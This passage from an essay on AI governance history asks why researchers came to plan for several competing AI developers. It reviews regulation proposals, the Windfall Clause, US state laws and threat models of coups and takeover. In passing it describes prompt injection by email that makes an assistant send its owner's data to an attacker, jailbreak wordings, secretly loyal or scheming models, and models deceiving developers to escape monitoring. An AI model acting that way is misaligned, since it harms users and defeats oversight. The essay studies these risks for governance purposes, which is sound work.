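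Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race between two or more cultures, each gradually giving up control over its technology. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. These are personal estimates rather than model output, but they show how far he had moved from the older expectation of a single winner.

The discussion mostly concerned a world where people already know how to align AI. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing it. Askell and colleagues were writing about that earlier stage. Christiano's objection does not refute their argument, because companies that cut corners may never get the well-aligned systems that would help them cooperate.

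### Gradual disempowerment and multi-agent risk

Christiano thought that people could lose control even without a sudden takeover. In a 2019 piece quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), he warned that machine learning would make us better at getting what we can measure and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Kulveit and colleagues also cite ARCHES and say that the risk they describe matches one that Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023. In that account, as in the Production Web, competition leads institutions to gradually hand control to AI, until the automated industries no longer need people and humanity dies out.

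This account assumes that institutions compete with each other. It doesn't require several AI developers, because all the companies in the economy could rent their AI from the same supplier. A sole supplier might be able to halt the process by changing or withdrawing its systems, which nobody in the Production Web can do. But it might not want to, since it would be earning money from every company that automated.

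*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI gradually erodes economic and political systems until they are more likely to collapse. It points out that such accounts commonly assume AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption may not hold, because developing advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and investors who expect a return, and a society whose institutions are failing might have trouble sustaining it. An interruption could give people time to recover control, but it might also reduce the number of developers by bankrupting the weaker ones.

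By 2025 the separate lines of research had many people in common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has more than forty authors, led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. They include Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on companies; three of Dafoe's co-authors on cooperative AI; Kulveit; Kasirzadeh; and Matija Franklin, who later helped to write DeepMind's paper on patchwork AGI.

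Research on cooperation among AI systems assumes that there are many such systems, which is now largely the case. Systems with the same aim can get in each other's way, systems with different aims can conflict, and systems that people rely on to check one another can collude. All three problems could arise even among agents that belong to one company.

Governments have begun to fund work on the subject. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report by researchers at the Gradient Institute, though its publication does not commit the government to any course of action. The report follows an earlier one on how to analyse the risks of groups of AI agents built on language models.

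## Regulation written for several laboratories

Askell and colleagues gave regulation as one reason why drug companies rarely compete by skipping safety tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described what such regulation might look like for AI. The paper lists 24 contributors from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they don't all endorse every claim in it. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, had written the 2019 paper with Askell, and Dafoe and Garfinkel gave feedback.

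Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knows whether a model has such an ability. They thought no model was that dangerous by 2023, but that regulators should assume the next generation might be.

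### Unexpected abilities, misuse and copying

One of the paper's three reasons for special rules is the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly. Some researchers think this is only an effect of measurement. If a model has to get all five digits of an answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 59%, even if the underlying skill improves steadily. Anderljung and colleagues reply that getting the whole answer right is often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would predict it.

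Users also discover abilities after release, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to other software. A regulator can worry about surprises like these without expecting a fast takeoff, because they involve single abilities in models that are otherwise improving smoothly.

The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Users find wordings that get around its safeguards. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker its owner's data. Developers often can't tell good uses from bad ones, since a model that writes a clear company newsletter can also write clear propaganda.

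Dangerous abilities can also spread, which Anderljung and colleagues call the proliferation problem. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. They might get it if the developer published it, somebody stole it or another company reproduced it. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, users posted it on public websites within a week. Developers commonly matched or improved on a competitor's new result within one to two years.

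One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure such a gap. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which did better on many tests, in December 2021. To the public, DeepMind looked 19 months behind. But DeepMind seems to have had Gopher by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, and to have kept it private for a year.

### Standards, reporting and licences

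Anderljung and colleagues propose that companies, academics and consumer representatives write safety standards together, and that governments later make some of those standards law. Regulators would use compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers to learn what companies were doing. To get companies to comply, governments could start with voluntary certification and move on to fines or licences.

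Under the standards, a developer would check what dangerous things a model can do and how reliably it follows instructions before releasing it, and outside experts would examine it too. If they found no severe risk, the developer could release it without special restrictions. If the results were unclear, the developer might have to guard the model closely and watch for trouble for about a year. If the model had both safe and dangerous uses, the developer might have to verify customers' identities and block some applications. If nothing made the model safe enough, the developer would keep it off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it. After a release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the tests, perhaps every three months.

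A government could require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licences were justified only for the most dangerous work, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 might be excessive. They gave two reasons for covering training as well as release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally first. They also mention a model that its developer never releases widely, but uses to create intellectual property that it then distributes. Their case for regulation therefore included internal use, though most of their detailed standards concern release.

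The paper also suggests that developers avoid large jumps in capability. A rule could limit the computing power used to train a new model to a multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. Suppose the multiple is four and the largest safe model took 10²⁶ operations to train. If algorithms have since become twice as efficient, the next model may use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Christiano predicted that AI would probably advance without large jumps, whereas this rule would forbid them. If everyone measured from the same model, the rule would restrain the leader more than its followers. A company that had only reached 10²⁵ operations could increase its computing power twentyfold in one step, while the leader could only double it.

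### Which proposals need several developers

Much of this would work with any number of developers, but some of it would not.

| Part of the proposal | What it takes for granted | Use if one developer is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing proliferation | Others can steal, copy or reproduce a model | Still useful against theft, but may help the leader stay ahead |
| Standards based on industry practice | Several companies try out safety methods | Weaker, because the leader's methods are the only ones tried at its level |
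| Licences | A handful of companies can afford frontier models | Useful, and easier to enforce |
| Help for smaller companies | Newcomers can enter the market | Useful only if they can still catch up |
| Risk assessments and outside testing | Somebody is building a dangerous model | Useful |

Anderljung and colleagues seem more worried about having too many developers than about having only one. Their approach relies partly on frontier models staying expensive. They say that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate how people use AI and to prepare defences. They also mention the opposite danger, that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and they want regulators to be able to prevent abuses of market dominance.

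The paper bases its claim that there will be followers on the cost of training and on how quickly developers have reproduced each other's results. Its 286 references don't include Christiano's essay on takeoff, Drexler's report or Bostrom's book. They do include other work by Christiano and a forum post about a strange word that made GPT-3 malfunction, so the omission doesn't reflect a general avoidance of such writers or of informal sources. People can be influenced by things they don't cite, but the paper's argument doesn't need a theory of takeoff or comparable developers. A follower two years behind is close enough to make proliferation a problem, but could be much too far behind to compete with the leader.

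### A promise from the eventual winner

Someone who expects a single winner wants commitments that will still matter after the race, such as company pledges to assist a leading rival or the Windfall Clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel, Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract now that would oblige them to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. O'Keefe says in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that the name comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

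What a company owes depends on its annual profits as a share of the whole world's output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its band. The report offers these rates as an illustration:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

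Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion and 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is about $24 billion. On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing.

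The clause raises far more money when one company earns most of the profits. If world output is $100 trillion and AI companies together earn 4% of it, a single company earning all of that profit would owe $609 billion. Four companies with equal shares would owe $9 billion each, or $36 billion in total, and forty companies with equal shares would owe nothing.

However, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign while several could still win and none had a clear prospect of winning, because the promise is cheap for a company that will probably never have to keep it. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion every year from 2060, and put the present cost of its promise at $649 million. They take a tenth off the value for each year of delay; dividing by 1.1 each year, the usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, gives about $1.1 billion. At a 50% chance, the promise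 would cost fifty times as much.

The clause accommodates both views, because it suits a world with several plausible winners at the start and pays out most if only one or a few of them succeed. O'Keefe and colleagues thought AI might become an oligopoly or even a monopoly, partly because data from one field can help a general system in others. But they also considered a future in which abilities don't transfer well and each industry has its own monopoly. In a shorter paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) describe a future in which "advanced AI services" bring huge profits to very few. They do not assume, as readers of Drexler might, that a large number of services would have many different owners.

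Signing a windfall clause early may be less urgent than previously thought. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to a model of an AI race and finds that companies often have more reason to join once they know each other's capabilities. Sharing profits under the clause might also make a race safer by reducing what the 2013 race model calls enmity.

But the clause works only if someone can make the winner pay. O'Keefe and colleagues propose safeguards against a company moving its profits to a subsidiary, though they admit that the clause alone probably can't deal with a company that deliberately breaks the contract. A court can enforce a contract against a very rich company, but probably not against one with a decisive strategic advantage.

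### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains several measures like those Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same figure as a possible threshold, and estimated that this much computing would cost roughly $100 million or more. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Both thresholds are fixed, so a company's duties don't depend on how many competitors it has or how far behind they are.

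Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.

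Two details of the law make little sense unless there are several developers. The plan has to explain how the company uses "industry-consensus best practices", but a single developer would have no other developers to form a consensus with. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services also has to produce an anonymous summary of incidents each year, which would not hide the company's identity if there were only one frontier developer.

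New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

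The revenue thresholds work best for companies that sell AI. Suppose a company raises $20 billion from investors, trains the most capable model in the world and sells nothing. In California, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't need a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If it never released the model, it wouldn't need to publish a report on it either. Almost its only duties would be to report critical incidents and avoid misleading the public. It would fall below New York's threshold too. The companies now in the lead earn far more than $500 million, and a subsidiary of a large company would still meet California's threshold because affiliates' revenue counts. But the company in this example closely resembles the secretive project Kokotajlo described.

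The threshold for computing power is more likely to miss followers. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, after two years a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with a sixteenth as many. A leader will probably still use much more than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislature recognised that companies behind the frontier might become dangerous, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

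A single winner might also be a government. California's law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do little to restrain a national project.

### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws. The power to block dangerous models could restrain a single leading developer, but only if it covers models the developer uses only internally.

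Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That might stop a leading company from selling the model, but would not by itself stop the company from using it for research while it waits. If approval takes six months and the company builds a better model every three, its own researchers will always be about two models ahead of its customers. Its competitors will also wait longer to study its models.

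The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, could do the most to restrain a single leader. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A ceiling on capability would let followers catch up with the leader, but an equal limit on every developer's growth rate could leave the leader just as far ahead in relative terms.

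Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated, AI will be able to complete tasks 32 times as long by then.

### Models that stay inside the company

Common rules can restrain the leading company, since it is subject to the same safety tests and audits as the others. But a rule that takes effect only when a model is released may not cover the leader's best model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced AI will exist first inside the companies that develop it, and that some of it may never be released.

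They reason that good AI researchers are scarce and that a company can use its best model to do some of the researchers' work, so the leading companies are best placed to extend their lead. The report describes this process as "winner takes all". As this advantage grows, companies may release less to gain a competitive edge. The report is about rules for AI companies in general, but it returns to the possibility of a single winner, and its argument doesn't require a sudden jump.

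Stix and colleagues worry that a company might unknowingly let a scheming AI, which secretly pursues its own aims, take over its research. They also worry that a company could gain enough power to disrupt democracy before anyone outside noticed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mainly begin when a model is released. Members of the public who use a model notice problems, which the company often fixes, but models that only employees use don't get this scrutiny.

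Laws can cover internal use, though, and some already do. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than releasing a model to the public. California later defined it narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, but added separate duties for internal use. Large developers must plan for the risks of using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also explain how they review their precautions before using a model extensively inside the company.

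They also have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The requirement to report incidents also covers internal use. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the developer has to report it even if nobody has been hurt.

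These duties give the state information about dangers, but not necessarily about who is ahead. A company could double its lead without increasing any of the risks in California's definition. A lead as short as most recent ones could begin and end between two summaries. The office will receive summaries from all the large developers and may be able to compare them, but the law doesn't give it the power to slow any of them down. Illinois's auditors might learn more if they examine internal use, but they will only have to do so once a year.

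Evaluators who work inside a company can follow events more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

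Such access could show that a company was pulling ahead with models it had not released. Outsiders would need evidence like METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR now has agreements with two leading competitors, so its staff may be among the few people who can judge the gap between them, though confidentiality may prevent them from discussing it.

Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators depend on the companies' consent. A company building a decisive lead would have a strong reason to withdraw that consent. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would work for the government, and the company couldn't simply ask them to leave.

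## Which arguments carried the shift

Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have now written rules for several AI companies at once, much as governance researchers had proposed. It is surprisingly hard to find texts in which those researchers conclude that several developers would stay close together because takeoff would be gradual. That step is central to a simple account of how they came to plan for several developers, parts of which are true. In this account, Christiano's essay of February 2018 persuaded people that takeoff would be gradual, so they expected several developers to stay close together and began working on rules for all of them.

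### What the texts argue for

| Text | Continuous progress | Many AI systems | Comparable developers | Multipolar outcome | Work it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Not discussed | No | Assumes competing teams | No, the first AI ends the race | Build trust, share discoveries, merge teams |
| Christiano, 2018 | Argues for it | Leaves it open | Hints at it | Leaves it open | No programme |
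| Dafoe, 2018 | Gives both sides | Mentions services as a safety technique | Leaves it open | One possibility among several | Study races, agreements and institutions |
| Drexler, 2019 | No, progress may be very fast | Argues for it | Leaves it open | Describes how one could be stable | Use competing services as checks, prepare defences |
| Askell and colleagues, 2019 | Cites the case for it | Not discussed | Assumes it | Not discussed | Joint safety research, more oversight |
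| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Accepts it | Not discussed | Argues that it could fail | Argues that it could fail | No programme |
| Dafoe, 2020 | Says priorities depend partly on it | One of three perspectives | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | A broad portfolio |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Doesn't need it | Argues for it | Argues that rivals will imitate | Leaves it open | Study delegation by several people to several systems |
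| Dafoe and colleagues, 2020 | Doesn't need it | Assumes it | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it | Make AI better at cooperation |
| Critch, 2021 | Doesn't need it | Assumes it | Assumes many companies | Describes one that ends badly | Study competition as well as single systems |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it | Expects followers | Not discussed | Standards, reporting and licences |

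None of these texts contains the argument that continuous progress will keep developers comparable. Christiano comes closest, with a brief remark about rivals who spend money earlier, while Critch and Krueger base their case for imitation on incentives. People mostly drew the inference in forum discussions, where Kokotajlo found and attacked it.

### Slow takeoff as the cause

If Christiano's essay changed people's plans, governance work from before February 2018 should mostly concern a single winner. Later papers should cite the essay when giving reasons to expect several developers, and researchers' recollections of the shift should mention it.

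The dates make it less likely that the essay caused the shift. The July 2017 draft of Dafoe's agenda is weak evidence of his earlier views, because he later revised it. The abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford on 25 January 2018, a month before the essay, is stronger evidence. In it, he lists an oligopolistic global market, shifts in national power and strategic instability among the challenges AI could bring. So he already thought it plausible that a few powerful companies would share the market, although they might not be equally strong.

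The 2013 race model also fits the simple account poorly, because it has several competing teams but includes no argument for gradual progress. However, it assumes a single winner, and in 2017 Dafoe was still planning for an organisation in control of superintelligence. Researchers therefore had several competitors in mind well before 2018. The expectation that one of them would win and end the race faded afterwards, which is a smaller change than the simple account describes.

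Citations also give the simple account little support. Dafoe's agenda cites the essay, as do Askell and colleagues, but neither uses it as a reason to expect comparable developers. Anderljung and colleagues don't cite it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a policy paper, does clearly state the inference that if AI improves military power only gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep up, but it appeared in December 2024, far too late to have started the change.

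The slow takeoff argument still had some influence. In his September 2020 essay, Dafoe wrote that research priorities depend partly on how fast someone expects takeoff to be. The dates don't rule out influence from older versions of the argument either. Hanson had been making his case since 2008, Grace and Christiano were discussing Bostrom's book online in 2014, and Dafoe cites all three. Conversations in Oxford and Berkeley, which are hard to date, could have spread these ideas long before the best-known essay about them appeared.

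### The services model as the cause

The timing fits Drexler's AI services model better, since he was circulating his documents from December 2016 and Dafoe was among those who commented on them. If the model persuaded governance researchers to plan for several developers, we would expect them to mention services when they explain who will build advanced AI.

Researchers mention Drexler's AI services as a safety technique, as an example of an AI ecology, or as a precedent for patchwork AGI. These uses all concern the number of systems. Drexler gave researchers a way to talk about many AI systems interacting, and probably made it more respectable to study them, but he did not claim that many organisations would own the systems, and researchers don't cite him for that claim.

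### Visible companies and rival states

Researchers might have changed their assumption because they saw many comparable developers in the world. If so, we would expect them to cite actual companies and governments, and to have done so before the theoretical arguments became popular.

Dafoe repeatedly cited developments among AI companies and governments in 2017. His Boston talk discussed the market value of AI companies and China's support for a national champion. In slides for a machine learning conference, he quoted Hassabis's view that a race would be especially hard to prevent once national governments were involved, and then turned to governments' AI strategies. Anderljung and colleagues later used the same kind of evidence, describing how quickly developers reproduced each other's results.

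Dafoe's own account of his career supports the same conclusion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled studying whether people control technological change, and then great-power politics and peace. He concluded that a new technology creates an option and that military and economic competition forces people to take it, because a group that refuses loses resources to one that accepts. He thinks coordination matters so much because a world that could coordinate could limit AI to safe uses, even if developers had solved only 90% of the alignment problem. If great powers remained in conflict, each power's obedient AI might still help it fight a devastating war, even after developers had solved alignment completely. None of this requires a view about takeoff. But he was speaking years later, and people tend to make their careers sound more orderly than they were.

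Visible competition between AI developers is a better explanation for why people studied races than for why they expected the developers to be closely matched. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) mention a dataset of AI models. When they kept only the models that cost most to train, the dataset included models from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty afterwards. Most near-frontier developers therefore appeared after Dafoe and others had begun to plan for several. Their arrival can explain why the assumption of comparable developers lasted and entered law, but not why researchers first adopted it.

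### Work that outsiders could use

A new field also needs students, publishers and officials who will read its work. If that need influenced what the field studied, we would expect researchers to have favoured questions that existing disciplines could already handle, and to say that they wanted to reach those readers.

There is some evidence that they did. The Centre for the Governance of AI describes Dafoe's agenda as a foundation for introducing researchers to the important problems, with references to published articles on each. Political scientists already knew how to study arms races and treaties. Dafoe also estimates that most of the value of research lies in training experts and connecting them with people in power, which suggests the same motive.

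Brundage (2019) approached the subject through another discipline. His dissertation at Arizona State University treated AI as a general purpose technology and connected it to responsible research and innovation, an existing body of work on how scientists and the public can steer new technology. His committee approved it in April 2018, two months after Christiano's essay, but most of the work was probably older, since dissertations take years.

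The wish to reach universities and governments may have encouraged work on races and institutions, but scholars did not have to give up writing about superintelligence to get published. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what good policy would look like for a world expecting machine superintelligence. They had a first version in 2016, and Oxford University Press published the chapter in a book on the ethics of AI.

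Of the four explanations, visible competition has the best evidence, and the arrival of people trained to study competition between states also contributed. The services model better explains the interest in many interacting systems, and arguments about takeoff helped to justify a broader portfolio by 2020. These causes probably reinforced each other. For example, a political scientist who already wanted to study treaties had good reason to welcome an argument that there would be time to negotiate them. Much of the evidence concerns Dafoe, whose reasons matter a great deal because he led one of the field's main research groups, but other people may have had different reasons.

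### How standard the assumption became

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) shows how researchers' opinions were divided soon after most of these texts appeared. In August 2020, its authors wrote to 135 prominent safety and governance researchers at places such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied, or 56%. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been responsible:

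- Superintelligence. A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking AI. Developers accidentally train several systems to seek influence, and people lose control once the systems are strong enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals. AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
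- War. Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Misuse. Somebody deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The averages were higher than most of these medians, between 15% and 25%, because some respondents gave very high estimates, including at least one of 70% or more for every scenario. But 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

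By 2020, a single system taking over was only one of several scenarios that researchers took seriously. About 69% of respondents thought it less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that respondents might have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first, without changing their minds about fast takeoff.

The survey did not ask how many developers there would be, so the answers do not show that respondents expected comparable developers. One company could train all of the influence-seeking systems, and the person misusing AI could be the head of the leading project. The categories also overlapped, and Clarke and colleagues advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They thought the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, so in 2021 they were still complaining that researchers had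 neglected the alternatives to a single winner.

Three years after the survey, Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, catalogued the field. It has a single entry on the debate over fast and slow takeoff, alongside one on historical jumps in technology. CAIS is one of twelve names in a list of possible forms of advanced AI. By contrast, Maas names nine leading companies that were trying to build AGI and seven Chinese companies and institutes working on general AI, as well as large technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. He also lists dozens of ways to influence AI, through boards, audits, chip exports, insurance, liability, licences, courts and standards bodies. Dafoe's 2018 agenda described four kinds of international institution in much less practical detail.

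Work on companies and policy tools had evidently grown, but the catalogue can't show how fast. Maas didn't count publications by year, and a long-running argument may take up one line while a dozen barely studied policy tools take up twelve. He sometimes listed a subject without sources because he hadn't found much work on it. He also estimated that he had captured at best about 70% of the research on many questions, partly because much of it was unpublished.

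Researchers still asked questions about a single leader. Under history, Maas includes the long American lead in stealth aircraft and China's limited success in copying them, despite extensive spying and access to the wreck of one that had crashed in Serbia. Such cases would help in estimating how long a lead in AI could last. The review also has entries on nationalising companies and on using AI to make a totalitarian government permanent. These topics make up only a few entries in a very long catalogue. By 2023, practical proposals normally started by assuming several developers, even though the field had not agreed that they would remain comparable.

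### Who controls the leading project

Bostrom distinguished the people who build a powerful system from those who decide what happens to it. A few researchers returned to this distinction in 2025. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) objected to the view that everything depends on whether developers align AI with human wishes. They listed takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger. They added that they were not accusing the field of AI governance of caring only about misaligned AI, since Dafoe's 2018 agenda covered much more.

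*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, examines this danger most closely. Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms human experts could remove that check in three ways:

1. A leader replaces people with AI systems that openly obey the leader. A president might insist that military robots follow presidential orders, in a hurry and during a crisis, without anybody settling what the robots should do when an order is illegal.
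2. Somebody makes AI systems secretly loyal. The head of an AI company could have its research systems hide a loyalty in the next generation of AI, which would then build the same loyalty into its successors, until an army bought some of them.
3. A few people keep the best AI for themselves. They could use it to invent weapons, break into military networks or plan a conventional coup.

Davidson and colleagues say their argument doesn't require a single leading project, although having one would make the risk much higher. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its AI for hidden loyalties, and the army and the government would probably both buy from the same supplier.

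They thought the number of frontier projects was likely to fall. Costs at the frontier were growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to match any given model was falling by two-thirds each year. Under these trends, many developers can match older models but very few can build the best one. For example, if the best model costs $1 billion to train and the price of computing stays the same, two years later somebody can match that model for about $111 million, but the new best model costs $6.25 billion, or 56 times as much.

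Governments might also merge the leading projects for security. Leads have stayed short so far, but automated research could lengthen them. Davidson gave a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A rival four months behind would then trail by about as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. Davidson and colleagues also give reasons why the number of leading projects might rise, including model theft, higher profits and the Chinese company DeepSeek's success at relatively low cost, but they found these weaker.

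The report recommends that companies audit their models for secret loyalties, adopt security that would stop even senior executives from tampering with them, and give several independent groups access to their best systems. It also recommends that armies buy AI from more than one supplier and that nobody control enough military AI to stage a coup. It advises governments to avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce some other risk.

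That last piece of advice contradicts the 2013 race model, in which merging teams makes everyone safer. Armstrong and colleagues feared that hurried developers would lose control of their AI, while Davidson and colleagues fear that people who do control it will use it to seize power. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously has to decide which is larger before recommending whether the leading projects should merge. Davidson and colleagues don't settle this. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, so their report is better evidence of how a coup could happen than of how likely one is.

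They call the implications of such advanced AI "understudied", which seems fair compared with the attention given to races and safety standards. But publications may understate the amount of work on leading projects, because some of it happens inside those projects. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that while he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, he was informally advising DeepMind founders Hassabis and Shane Legg. He later joined the company because he could give better advice when he understood the decisions they faced, and because he wanted to support leaders who were careful and wise. Someone who expected a single winner would do much the same. But such advice works only if the leaders are willing to take it, and an adviser they employ is not well placed to limit their power.

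### States that might try to dominate

Another recent policy paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), distinguishes two degrees of dominance by a country. A country might gain weapons that let it overpower others without threatening their nuclear deterrents, such as a cyberweapon that destroys infrastructure. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" that leaves its rivals at its mercy, for example by locating every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher.

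Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not wait for a country to reach superintelligence. A country that races to build it endangers everybody if it loses control of it, and still endangers its rivals if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and they could do so fairly easily, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Each power knows this and so holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they suggest that countries explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let others see what goes on inside them.

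Under this strategy, several powers remain because they stop each other from winning. The strategy would be unnecessary if slow takeoff reliably kept them level. It depends on rivals noticing a project in time, which gets harder if the most advanced models stay inside a company and improve quickly. It also offers little protection against a chief executive or president who uses AI to take over their own country, unless foreign governments see that as a threat too.

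In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. To win, a country would have to avoid three dangers that follow from these assumptions. China and Russia would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The technology would have to improve extremely fast, which is when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. And if they kept control, the few people in charge would have more power than any court or legislature at home.

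Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In the earlier game between companies A and B, each did better by cutting corners whatever the other did. In a trust dilemma, restraint by both is the best result for each. Suppose, with numbers added here for illustration, that a country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With p as the probability that the rival holds back, it should hold back too if

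4p > 3p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is more than one half. Inspections that raised each side's confidence from 40% to 60% would therefore be enough to stop the race.

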